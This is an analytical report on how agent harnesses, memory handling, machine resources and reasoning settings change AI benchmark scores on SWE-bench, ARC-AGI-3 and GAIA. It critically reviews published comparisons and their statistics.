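Four of the models also ran on 445 easier tasks. Where Liu and Han repeated a run, the table gives the average of the two scores, in percent.

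| Model | OpenCode | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 (on 391 of the tasks) | 93.4 | 95.1 | 93.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 83.6 | 83.4 | 81.8 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 70.1 | 78.2 | 79.3 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 66.6 | 69.7 | 70.9 |

Applying Zhang and colleagues' equation to this grid attributes about 84 squared points of variance to the model, 2 to the harness and 3 to their interaction, almost the reverse of what Zhang and colleagues found. Liu and Han's models differ widely in strength and their harnesses are all mature products, so their design favours the model, just as the earlier design favoured the harness. A variance split depends on which models and harnesses are in the grid, so someone who wants a large or small ratio of model to harness variance can get it by choosing them accordingly.

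Liu and Han's direct comparisons are more informative. In eight of the twelve comparisons between two harnesses on one model, Liu and Han could rule out a difference of more than 5 points. Averaged over the four models, scores with Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points, although mini-SWE-agent gives the model only a command line and does not manage its history.

The two runs behind the DeepSeek averages show how a single run can mislead. In the first, the three harnesses finished within 0.2 points of each other. In the second, mini-SWE-agent was 3.4 points behind OpenCode, a statistically significant difference that someone could have published as a harness effect. When Liu and Han combined the runs, the difference shrank to 1.8 points and was no longer significant. They calculate that an experiment with 45 tasks would detect a true 13-point difference only about half the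 time.

SWE-bench Verified may understate the role of the harness, because models have probably seen many of its fixes in training and need less help with fixes they remember. OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark in February 2026 because of such contamination, according to its *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*. Top models also have little room to improve. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, now archived, lists Claude Opus 5 at 97% in mini-SWE-agent, so no harness could add more than 3 points. But Liu and Han got similar results with one DeepSeek model on other kinds of tasks. On 400 spreadsheet tasks, they ruled out differences of more than 2 points between harnesses, and on 150 data-analysis tasks, Claude Code ranked first in one run and last in the next.

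With GLM-5.3-Flash on the hard tasks, the most expensive harness cost three to four times as much as the cheapest, with no detectable gain in tasks solved. With Claude Opus 5.5, costs across harnesses were within 10% of each other. Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every step, compared with 800 for mini-SWE-agent, but a model can still use more tokens in mini-SWE-agent if it takes more steps there.

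### Where the harness still changes the score

Two exceptions stand out in Liu and Han's data. Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other harnesses on the larger task set, probably because OpenCode, unlike Claude Code, did not ask the model to continue when a reply reached the maximum length. In OpenCode, 34 attempts ended at that limit, and 33 of them failed. The second exception is DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which scored 14 points higher in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent on the 45 hard tasks, though the two harnesses were less than 2 points apart on the larger set.

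A small context window has a similar effect. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) compared two configurations of one harness on 169 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with the window limited to about 20,000 tokens. The experimental configuration raised the number of complete solutions from 43 to 72. With a wide window, the two configurations scored about the same on this benchmark.

Faulty connections between harness and benchmark can matter more than either of these. Liu and Han cite a study in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one. An outsider who saw only the first score would have concluded that the harness or the model performed very poorly. They also cite cases in which developers trained models on one harness's records and the models scored up to 29 points lower in another harness.

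Some of the newest comparisons still show large gaps between harnesses. *EverydayBench* (2026), a test of 77 everyday digital tasks, ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna in four harnesses. The model passed 32.5% of the tasks (25) in OpenAI's own harness, Codex, and 13% (10) in Alibaba's Qwen Code. This difference is too large to dismiss as ordinary variation between runs. Luna could have an advantage in its own developer's harness, but Liu and Han found little sign of one for Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code. With that model, Claude Code did not lead the other harnesses on the hard tasks and was about 2 points ahead on the rest.

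*Zero2Repo* (2026) tests agents on building whole repositories from scratch. Changing the harness raised GPT-6 Astra from 12 to 15 solved tasks out of 17 and Claude Opus 5.5 from 11 to 14, a gain of about 18 percentage points each. A task counts as solved only if every hidden test passes, and the leading setup failed one of its two unsolved tasks despite passing 505 of 507 tests. Because near misses count as failures and each task has only one counted run, small differences in luck can change the score substantially.

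*Pairing Matters* (2026) looked at which tasks the models solved as well as how many. Qwen3-Coder solved 79 tasks in at least one of six harnesses, compared with 62 for GLM-4.7-F. But GLM-4.7-F solved 15 tasks in all six, compared with five for Qwen3-Coder. A developer free to choose the harness could make a good case for Qwen3-Coder, while a customer limited to one harness might prefer the more consistent GLM-4.7-F.

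Several leaderboards deal with these problems by using a locked-harness comparison, in which every model runs in the same harness. One SWE-bench board uses mini-SWE-agent, and the Center for AI Safety uses a command-line harness called Terminus-2, according to its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. Epoch AI considers a standard harness good enough for comparing models, but recommends leading products such as Claude Code for finding out how much the best systems can do. Locking the harness removes one source of confusion but may introduce a bias. If a leaderboard had chosen OpenCode, for example, a rule about long replies would have lowered Qwen3.8-27B's score by 8 or 9 points. Zhang and colleagues also accept locked comparisons, provided that the evaluator discloses the harness.

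### Memory limits on the test machine

Scores can change even when the model, prompt and harness software stay the same. Anthropic ran the experiment in *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* after its Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores did not match the official leaderboard. The benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's system treated that amount as a hard limit and killed any container that exceeded it, even briefly. The official leaderboard's provider let containers exceed it temporarily.

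Anthropic then ran one Claude model in one harness under six resource settings, from strict enforcement of the recommended amount to no limit at all. Infrastructure errors fell at every step. The main results were these:

| Resource ceiling | Tasks lost to infrastructure errors | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended amount (1x) | 5.8% | Baseline |
| Three times that amount (3x) | 2.1% | No significant change from 1x (p = 0.40) |
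| No ceiling | 0.5% | 6 points above 1x (p < 0.01) |

Up to three times the recommended amount, the extra headroom mostly prevented crashes. Success barely changed, because most of the agents that had crashed were failing anyway. Beyond that point, errors fell by another 1.6 points but success rose by almost 4, so agents must also have been solving tasks they could not solve before. They could now install large software packages or run test suites that needed a lot of memory.

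One task requires the agent to fit a statistical network to data. Some models first install a standard set of data-science packages, and under a tight memory limit the machine runs out of memory before they have written any code. Others write the mathematics from scratch, which uses far less memory. The limit therefore favours some models over others, much as a harness does. Anthropic found that the effect had the same direction in several of its own models but varied in size, and it did not rigorously test models from other companies.

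The effect was smaller on SWE-bench. Anthropic ran 227 problems ten times each and found that five times the baseline memory raised the score by 1.54 points. It also noticed that pass rates seemed to vary with the time of day, perhaps because the model responds more slowly when traffic is heavy, but did not measure this formally.

Anthropic advises scepticism about leaderboard differences below 3 points unless the evaluators have documented and matched their configurations. The top two models on Scale AI's public SWE-bench Pro leaderboard were 2.4 points apart in September 2026.

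## ARC-AGI-3 and its two official scores

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark made up of puzzle games, provides one of the largest and best-documented examples of a harness effect. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that the AI researcher François Chollet co-founded, publishes the benchmark and now runs leading models on it in two harnesses. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize, September 2026) reports that the model scored 62.7% in one harness and 98.6% in the other at the same reasoning effort. The harnesses differ mainly in how much information the model keeps from one move to the next.

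### Games without instructions

Each game takes place on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. At each step, the model receives the grid as text, along with the available actions, and chooses one action. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, explains that the model gets no rules, no stated goal and no list of objects. The model has to explore, work out what counts as winning, and apply what it has learned to harder levels. In one game, the player moves through a maze with guards and moving patrols. When ARC Prize (2026) launched the benchmark in March, leading models scored less than 1%.

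The scoring rule rewards models for using few actions and does not penalize long thinking. ARC Prize first had about 500 members of the public play the games, without selecting them for skill at puzzles. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who finished. A model's score depends on how its action counts compare with these baselines, combined across all the games. To reach 100%, it must finish every level in no more actions than the baseline.

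ARC Prize also says that humans score 100%. This means that people can solve every game, but a typical person scores much lower. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official gameplay logs that the average tester scored 48%.

Anyone can play the 25 public games. Official scores come from a "semi-private" set, which ARC Prize sends only to companies that agree not to retain the data. ARC Prize keeps a third set for its own competition.

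### A deliberately plain harness

The only official harness at launch was minimal. According to ARC Prize's documentation from May, the model could reply with the name of an action in ordinary text or with a structured message containing exactly one action. One type of action also needed a pair of coordinates. The model had no code interpreter, and ARC Prize keeps web search off because it could leak the semi-private games.

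The foundation wanted every company's model to use the same interface, and people and models to take the same test. A plain harness also guards against overfitting. The technology site Noqta describes a harness tuned to particular public games. With it, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on one game and 0% on another. If companies could use harnesses like that, the leaderboard would partly measure how much engineering each had put into the games.

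### The two settings OpenAI changed

GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July 2026, scored 7.8% on the official test, and its predecessor GPT-5.5 scored 0.4%. OpenAI found Sol's low score puzzling because the model had solved open problems in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game. Prompted by ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, a study of why earlier models failed, OpenAI staff read through some of Sol's attempts.

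They traced much of the trouble to how the harness handled memory. Sol writes private reasoning before each action, and the harness deleted that reasoning as soon as the action was over. On the next turn, Sol had its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans and guesses behind them, so it had to interpret the game from scratch. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, so in a long game Sol lost the record of its early moves too.

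OpenAI rebuilt the harness on its newer programming interface and changed both behaviours with two settings. Retained reasoning keeps the model's private reasoning in the conversation from one move to the next. Compaction replaces earlier history with a summary when the conversation gets too long.

| | Official harness, July 2026 | OpenAI's version |
|---|---|---|
| Private reasoning after each move | Deleted | Kept |
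| History beyond the length limit | Oldest messages deleted | Summarised |
| Length limit | 175,000 characters | 175,000 tokens |
| GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games | 13.3% | 38.3% |

The score nearly tripled, and Sol used about a sixth as many output tokens. It spent less time thinking before each move because it no longer had to rediscover the game, and it followed more coherent strategies. Sol solved all six levels of one game in OpenAI's harness, while no leading model had got past the first level in the official harness.

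OpenAI ran this test itself and had an obvious interest in the result. Still, both runs used the same model on the same games, so the comparison isolates the effect of the harness far better than most published comparisons do. OpenAI changed both settings at once, so it is unclear how much each contributed to the 25-point gain. The length limit also changed from characters to tokens, but OpenAI says this made little difference because nearly all of the text is grids, in which one character is about one token.

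Sol's official 7.8% does not belong in this comparison because it comes from the semi-private games, while the 38.3% comes from the public ones. Comparing the two makes the improvement look almost fivefold. There is also no simple way to convert one score into the other. ARC Prize describes the public games as harder and expects higher scores on the semi-private games, yet Sol scored lower on them than on the public games in the same harness.

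The Decoder covered OpenAI's result as a claim to have beaten Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. That comparison has the same problem, because the 30.2% that ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) lists for that model, the record at the time, came from the official harness and the official games. The model also ran only at high reasoning effort because the testing period was short.

### GPT-6 Astra at six levels of effort

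By September, ARC Prize had adopted a version of OpenAI's approach as a second official condition. The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness uses the memory features that the model's developer designed, which for GPT-6 Astra are again retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize ran Astra in both harnesses at every reasoning effort and published the scores with the cost of each run.

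| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Gain from adapter (points) | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 | $38,166 | $21,298 |
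| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 | $49,791 | $23,457 |

Most reports compared 62.7% with 99.9%, the best score in each column, but those two runs used different levels of effort. The adapter adds 35.9 points when both runs use maximum effort, 45.1 at high effort, and 80.5 at low effort.

Across reasoning-effort settings, scores span 45 points in the Standard harness but only 3 in the Provider Adapter harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra with no reasoning effort in the adapter beats Astra at maximum effort in the Standard harness by 34 points. In B(M, H, e), H and e interact, so nobody could predict the effect of more effort without knowing the harness.

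A likely explanation is that, in the Standard harness, the model spends much of its effort rebuilding what it worked out on earlier moves. The adapter preserves that work, so even brief thinking is enough for these games. But scores so close to 100% leave little room for more effort to improve them, and effort might matter again in the adapter if the games were harder.

With reasoning effort set to "none" (the table's bottom row), Astra scored twice as high in the Standard harness as it did with low effort. ARC Prize reports single runs rather than averages, so this could be a real quirk of the model or partly chance. The adapter's 61.5-point gain in that row is also surprisingly large. If "none" means that Astra produces no private reasoning, the adapter has none to retain, and most of the gain must come from better handling of the game's history. OpenAI's July account put more weight on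 the lost reasoning.

Higher scores came at a lower cost. Every adapter run was cheaper than every Standard run, and adapter runs became steadily cheaper as effort rose. A model that understands a game finishes it in fewer moves and makes fewer requests, which probably accounts for most of the saving. On the 167 combinations of game and effort level that Astra solved in both harnesses, ARC Prize found that the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and were about 3.7 times faster. Astra at maximum effort in the adapter beat the human baseline on 96% of levels, with about half as many actions on average.

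### How much of the rise came from the model

The comparison that spread after Astra's launch was its 99.9% against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW had printed it too, but later clarified that the first score came from the adapter and the second from the older official harness. TNW proposed 62.7% against 7.8% as the fair comparison. By that measure, the new model accounts for about 55 of the 92 points between the headline scores, and the new harness accounts for the other 37, including the small effect of using high effort for one run and maximum effort for the other.

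This split depends on the Standard harness of September being the same as the official harness of July, which is uncertain. In July, according to OpenAI, the model could see brief notes alongside its past moves, and the harness deleted the oldest messages when the history grew too long. In September, ARC Prize said that the model could keep notes of its choice throughout a game. A model that writes good notes could gain a lot from keeping them for the whole game instead of losing them with the old messages.

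The two descriptions may refer to the same software, since OpenAI was listing the harness's faults and ARC Prize was listing its features. ARC Prize did not mention a revision in its September post, and Sol's official score is still the one from July. The harness is open source, so checking its revision history or rerunning Sol could settle the matter. Until then, the 55 points are best read as an upper estimate of Astra's advantage under identical conditions, assuming any change to the notes helped.

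Astra is clearly the stronger model in any case. With retained reasoning and compaction, Sol scored 38.3% on the public games, while Astra scored at least 98% on the semi-private games at every effort setting above "none". The two sets contain different games, but ARC Prize allows for a gap of only about 15 points between scores on them when it checks outside submissions.

### GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2

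In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3, which it did in the Provider Adapter harness. In the Standard harness it scored 70.3%, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a report on the foundation's results of 4 December, gives Fable 5.2's Standard score as 81.2%. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz had put it at 79% in November, which also places Fable 5.2 ahead of Astra.

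Fable 5.2's 97.72% on ARC-AGI-3 is almost certainly its adapter score. ARC Prize's *Results* page, which lists the figure, has one ARC-AGI-3 score per model and, as of 20 November, did not name the harness. However, the scores in the same column for GPT-6.2 (100.00%), GPT-6 (99.95%) and Google's Gemini 4 Argon (97.46%) all match those models' adapter scores, and 97.72% is much too high to be Fable 5.2's Standard score.

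| Model | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% | 16.5 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | 29.7 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% | 47.7 |

The top two models change places. Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 10.9 points in the Standard harness and trails it by 2.3 in the adapter. The 2.3-point gap is weak evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra is better, because each score is a single run and GPT-6 Astra's adapter scores varied by 3.2 points across effort settings. The differences between these models nearly disappear in the adapter. Even Gemini 4 Argon, which is 31 points behind Fable 5.2 in the Standard harness, is almost level with it there.

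The unlabelled column on the results page also makes progress over time hard to judge. Its entries for GPT-5.6 (7.78%) and Claude Opus 5 (30.16%) date from July, before the adapter existed. The column shows a rise of 92 points from GPT-5.6 to GPT-6 but doesn't indicate that the harness changed as well.

### One interface for all, or each model as deployed

ARC Prize defends the Standard harness partly because a shared interface lets people compare models from different companies directly. It also believes that a future artificial general intelligence, meaning a system that can learn any skill as efficiently as a person, should be able to solve the games with this harness. The harness supplies all the information the games require, and choosing what to write down is part of the challenge. When The Decoder covered the July dispute, ARC Prize similarly said that official scores leave out provider-specific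 settings to keep the comparison fair.

OpenAI replies that a test should match how a model is trained and used. It trains its models with their earlier reasoning kept in context, and runs them that way in ChatGPT and in its coding product, Codex. A harness that deletes the reasoning tests the models under conditions that they did not meet in training and that most users will never create. OpenAI adds that a generic harness that dropped reasoning had caused a low public score before. It recommends that anyone comparing models rely on tests that use its production settings.

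The case for a single interface is weaker if the interface does not affect all models equally. The Decoder reported that one point of contention was whether ARC Prize had used an older style of programming interface that lacked features already present in Claude's. Even with identical software, moving from the adapter to the Standard harness lowers Gemini 4 Argon's score by 47.7 points and Fable 5.2's by only 16.5. The Standard ranking therefore reflects both how well each model learns new games and how well it works without its usual memory. Working without memory is a real skill, and Fable 5.2's score shows that current models can have a good deal of it, but it is of little use to a customer whose software preserves reasoning.

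The comparison with people also favours OpenAI. ARC Prize aims to give humans and machines the same test, but its human testers could remember what they were thinking a move earlier. The foundation treats tests with code tools as a separate condition because its human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad, though the notes in the Standard harness are a kind of scratch pad. Neither harness exactly reproduces the conditions the human testers had, but the adapter comes closer on memory.

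OpenAI was therefore right that its July score of 7.8% did not show that GPT-5.6 Sol was almost unable to learn unfamiliar games. But OpenAI's settings are not necessarily the right basis for comparing companies, because each company's adapter is different. An adapter score measures a model together with its developer's memory system, and the leading scores are now all above 97%, so they show little about which combination is best. Whether a developer misleads people by putting the higher score in its headline depends on what it says beside the number.

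### Where an adapter ends and a custom harness begins

According to Noqta, Chollet would allow general-purpose settings that are available to every user of a company's API, but not harnesses built to solve the benchmark. OpenAI's adapter meets this standard, since TNW confirms that it relies on documented features any developer can use. The foundation also wants its main leaderboard to list models with their reasoning settings, not complete products such as Codex or Claude Code.

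Other harnesses show why the foundation wants a limit. Zeng and colleagues built one called Schema, which has the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. They report 99% on the public games with two Claude models and 95.35% with GPT-5.6 Sol. If a game scored below 80, they ran it again with a stronger model or more effort and kept the better result. This favours high scores, like the prompt selection described earlier, but a gain from 13% to 95% is far too large to come from selection alone.

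The makers of Strands Agents, a general-purpose software kit, report that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with it, and they compare this with the model's official 30.16%. Outsiders can normally test only on the public games, so the two scores probably come from different sets of games, as the 7.8% and 38.3% scores did. Chollet's rule is also hard to apply to Strands Agents, which was not built for ARC-AGI-3 but is much more than a setting in a model's interface.

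ARC Prize has also tried Astra in a more powerful harness, PRO-LONG, which lets the model write and run code. For the maze game, Astra built a navigation program, then added modules for combat, for predicting the patrols, and for checking its predictions against the screen. The foundation treats such results as the joint performance of the model and its tools. It also runs a separate competition in which teams build their own agents. Memory was a large part of the problem there too. Faisal reports that the winner, Tufa Labs, scored 72.56%, and that first prize for a paper went to a method that keeps a complete record of the game and lets the model search it with code.

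### What the preserved reasoning hides

The adapter makes a model's success harder to explain. ARC Prize's May study of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 depended on recorded reasoning. Staff wrote a correct strategy for each public game, then had coding agents compare it step by step with the models' reasoning to find where the models went wrong. The Standard harness also keeps the model's notes visible, and ARC Prize learned from them that Astra had invented a compact shorthand for the games that recorded the positions of objects, the controls that moved them and the order of planned steps.

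In the Provider Adapter harness, the reasoning that Astra carries forward is "opaque", and ARC Prize says it does not see that reasoning. In OpenAI's July version, the harness only had to send an identifier for the previous reply, and OpenAI's system supplied the matching reasoning. Outsiders can watch replays, count moves and run the public games themselves, but they can't read what the model remembered, so they can't tell whether it worked out a game's rules early or acted on a lucky guess. They also can't check how much each company's system preserves, or give one company's preserved reasoning to another company's model. Researchers therefore can't yet run a factorial comparison of models and memory systems like those they have run with coding harnesses.

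### The testing policy in November

Earlier in 2026, ARC Prize's policy allowed only generic prompts, with no settings tailored to a model. In the version in force in late November, ARC Prize names both harnesses, says that they answer different questions, and promises to report their results separately with clear labels. The wording is slightly weaker than in the September post. ARC Prize said then that it would report both results from then on, but in the policy it says only that it "may" report results under the two conditions. The results page has a single unlabelled column, which falls short of the promise about labels.

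The spending rule does not match practice either. ARC Prize says that no semi-private run can cost more than $10,000, and notes on its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* likewise limited the display to systems that cost less than that. All twelve of GPT-6 Astra's runs exceeded the cap, and the cheapest cost $17,332. A strict limit would have affected the two harnesses differently, because the Standard runs cost between 1.5 and 2.5 times as much as the adapter runs at the same effort.

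## GAIA and other controlled studies of the elicitation gap

GAIA covers more everyday work than coding benchmarks or puzzle games. Its 466 questions require an assistant to browse the web, read files and images, and combine several steps into one short answer. In June 2026, the independent researcher Starace used part of GAIA for a factorial comparison of five models in three harnesses, after publicly registering predictions. The largest difference between two harnesses was 28 percentage points, for Claude Opus 4.7. Those harnesses gave the model different tools, and the figure also depends on how one treats a software fault.

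### Five models in three harnesses

Starace used the 53 questions in Level 1, the easiest of GAIA's three levels, and the 86 in Level 2. Each model was to attempt every question three times in each harness:

- ReAct is the standard single loop. The model alternates between thinking and using a tool until it submits an answer.
- Planner-Actor-Rater gives the model three roles. The planner lists the next steps, the actor carries them out with tools, and the rater accepts the answer or sends the work back with a reason.
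- Planner-then-executor has the model write a complete plan without tools. A fresh prompt then hands it the plan to carry out.

The design called for 6,255 runs, and 5,907 finished without a technical error. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at Level 2. A gap is the difference in percentage points between a model's scores with its best and worst harnesses. Runs that hit the software fault count as wrong answers in the last column and are excluded from the other columns.

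| Model | ReAct | Planner-Actor-Rater | Planner-then-executor | Gap | Gap, faulty runs counted as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4 | 50.7 | 24.5 | 26.2 | 20.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3 | 74.4 | 71.0 | 22.1 | 9.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8 | 83.7 | 82.4 | 27.9 | 14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 69.4 | 75.2 | 86.0 | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4 | 77.9 | 82.2 | 5.8 | 5.8 |

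A different model leads in each harness. Most of the leads are small enough to be chance, but Opus's drop from first in Planner-Actor-Rater to 21 points behind GPT-5.5 in ReAct is too large to be chance.

At Level 1, excluding the faulty runs, the gaps were 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet, 3 for Opus, 6 for Gemini and 4 for GPT-5.5. Starace had predicted a gap of at least 10 points for at least one model at this level, and Haiku's gap met that prediction. The prediction that Planner-Actor-Rater would beat ReAct at Level 2 held for the three Claude models, but the differences for Gemini and GPT-5.5 could be due to chance. Starace also expected planning first to help most on questions with attached documents. It did not, though only 16 questions had them.

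Small gaps in this study are weak evidence of a harness effect. Each gap is the best of three noisy scores minus the worst, which can't be negative, so a gap will appear even if the harness has no effect. An interval for this statistic almost has to lie above zero, so GPT-5.5's interval lying just above zero isn't the borderline evidence of an effect that Starace takes it to be. Judging by the published margins of error, chance alone would give GPT-5.5 a gap of about 4 points at each level, and the observed gaps were 4 and 6 points.

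### What the 28 points consist of

The software fault affected only Claude models, and only in the two harnesses with a planner. When a history grew long, the harness could remove earlier steps that contained web addresses. If Claude then tried to open one of those addresses, Anthropic's service returned an error code that Anthropic's software library couldn't read, and the run ended. Starace patched the library partway through, but 314 runs still had the fault.

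These would count as spurious failures under METR's guidelines, which is a good reason to drop them. But the fault tended to affect runs long enough to need shortening, and long runs probably come from harder questions. Dropping them from two harnesses' results but not from ReAct's makes those two harnesses look better than they are.

At Level 2, Opus answered correctly in 144 of 258 ReAct runs and 180 of 258 Planner-Actor-Rater runs. The fault spoiled another 43 of the Planner-Actor-Rater runs. The gap is 14 percentage points if all 43 would have failed anyway, and 28 if they would have succeeded as often as the other Planner-Actor-Rater runs. The true figure is probably in between.

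The difference in tools is a more serious problem. Starace planned to give all three harnesses the same tools, but ReAct kept its original ones, including a browser that the model operates page by page. The other two had a web search tool and a text editor instead. Any comparison with ReAct therefore reflects differences in the tools as well as the loop.

Planner-Actor-Rater and planner-then-executor do share a set of tools, and Opus's Level 2 scores differ by only 1.3 points between them. The difference is 3.5 points for Sonnet, 4.3 for GPT-5.5, 11 for Gemini and 26 for Haiku. So Opus's 28-point difference might come entirely from an awkward browser, and the experiment can't separate that from the benefit of a planner. The same problem affects the finding that ReAct is wasteful. It averaged 22 tool calls per run at Level 2, compared with 9 and 6 in the other harnesses, but operating a browser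 probably takes more calls than using a search tool.

Starace also departed from the registered plan by running the models without their reasoning modes, because reasoning costs had grown unpredictably in a pilot. A model that can't reason privately should benefit more from a harness that makes it write a plan, so the gaps are probably larger than they would be in normal use. Starace turned reasoning off by leaving the setting blank, which the evaluation software treats as disabled. If any developer's service reasons by default, its models would still have reasoned and so depended less on the harness, which could explain some of the difference between Claude and the other two.

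The firmest result is for Haiku, the weakest model. At Level 1, it got 46% of attempts right in both ReAct and Planner-Actor-Rater, but only 23% in planner-then-executor. Planner-Actor-Rater and planner-then-executor have the same tools, and the fault affected few of Haiku's runs at this level. An evaluator who used only planner-then-executor would have reported half the score Haiku got in the other two harnesses.

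### Whether gaps shrink as models improve

A statistical test showed clearly that the effect of the harness differs between models, and Opus had the largest gap of all at Level 2. Starace had predicted that the three flagship models, Opus, Gemini and GPT-5.5, would have smaller gaps than Sonnet and Haiku, as many evaluators would expect of stronger models, but concluded that the prediction had failed.

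The data fit the prediction better than that conclusion implies. With faulty runs dropped, the average gap at Level 2 was 17 points for the flagships and 24 for the other two models. At Level 1, the averages were 4 and 19. The flagships also have the smaller average gap at both levels when faulty runs count as wrong. Starace's regression compares every model with Opus, so some of its evidence against the prediction is that Gemini and GPT-5.5, which are also flagships, gained less than Opus did. Between the two harnesses with the same tools, Haiku is by far the most sensitive model. Five models are too few to settle the question, but these results don't show that sensitivity grows with capability.

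They do show that a small gap on easy questions may not last. Opus scored between 81% and 84% in every harness at Level 1, perhaps because it had little room to improve. Its gap appeared at Level 2, where it scored only 56% with ReAct. As models improve, evaluators move on to harder tests, where the gap can reappear.

Experiments with the computing budget give stronger evidence that the elicitation gap is not shrinking. In *More compute, more capability*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran agents with token limits from low to very high. Raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software engineering tasks by about 25%, and newer models gained more than older ones. On a health benchmark, however, every model levelled off within its usual budget. AISI thinks extra computing helps most where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code.

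These results are compatible if stronger models need less of some kinds of help but not others. A strong model can make its own plan, which may be why well-built coding harnesses now give similar scores with Claude Opus 5.5. But it can't give itself more tokens or a better browser, or recover memory that the harness has deleted, and GPT-6 Astra still gained 36 points on ARC-AGI-3 from better memory. This explanation remains a conjecture because no experiment has yet varied planning help, tools, memory and budget separately across several generations of models.

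### Larger gaps from looser comparisons

Starace notes that the 28-point difference is close to an earlier one for a different model and benchmark. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark et al., 2025) reports scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified of 33% with little elicitation and 62.2% with a lot. The first score came from the paper's own simple harness and the second from the best public leaderboard entry that used the model. The two setups could differ in prompts, tools, attempts, token budget and engineering time, so the 29-point difference doesn't measure the effect of any one of them.

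In another respect, this comparison is closer to a true elicitation gap than Starace's, because a public leaderboard draws on the work of many teams, whereas Starace chose the best of three harnesses. The gap also varies by benchmark. Pimpale and colleagues forecast a smaller one for Cybench, a set of hacking challenges.

Good results can come without months of engineering. In one experiment from June 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had to write a prompt that would make a smaller model produce poems that a hidden judge scored highly. It could learn what scored well only by submitting a limited number of poems to the judge. The researchers roughly doubled its results at every limit tested by making two changes. They added a note to the prompt saying that high scores were possible, with general advice on how to search for them. Whenever the agent tried to finish, they also replaced it with a fresh copy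 that had a summary of the work so far.

Adding only the remark about high scores raised GPT-5.5's normalised score from 0.13 to 0.41. Just telling an agent to keep working was much less effective. In 13 of 15 such runs, Opus wrote that it had run out of ideas or reached a plateau, with more than half the scoring budget unused on average.

Part of this gain came from information rather than elicitation, because the agent learned from the note roughly what score a good prompt could reach and that a score around 4 was far from the best. An agent working on a real problem usually doesn't get this information. The experiment also used only five judges and one kind of task. Still, the change took so little effort that an evaluator could easily have overlooked it, and nothing in an ordinary run showed that the agent had stopped far short of what it could do.

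### Stable rankings and distance from the best model

Starace cites two larger studies as related evidence. Neither measures how much a given model would gain from a better setup.

*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) tested whether evaluators could save money by running only a subset of a benchmark's tasks and still rank agents in the same order as the full set. It used results from 33 harnesses and more than 70 model configurations on eight benchmarks. The paper's finding that rankings remain stable when the harness changes refers to this agreement between the subset and the full set, not to whether the best model stays best in any harness.

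One of the tests sets aside all the agents that use a particular harness. It uses the remaining agents to pick tasks, then checks how well results on those tasks predict the full results of the agents set aside. With the best selection method for each benchmark, the rank correlation averaged 0.92, where 1 means identical order. Predictions of the actual scores were much worse, explaining about 65% of the variation. Every agent keeps its own harness, so the test doesn't measure what would happen if two models swapped harnesses. Some of the agreement is also automatic because the selected tasks count towards the full score. Seven of the eight benchmarks have only two harnesses each.

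Ndzomga argues that rankings are safer than scores because stretching or shifting the whole scale doesn't change the order. That is true if a harness affects every model the same way, but Starace's results and the reversals in the coding grid show that it may not.

The other study, *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026), audits academic papers by comparing the models that researchers tested with the best model publicly available at the time. Starace quotes a median gap of 10.85 points across 4,766 papers. Gringras and Salahshoor's September revision reports 10.45 points across 12,668 papers, and 4,766 is the number of papers whose full text they could analyse.

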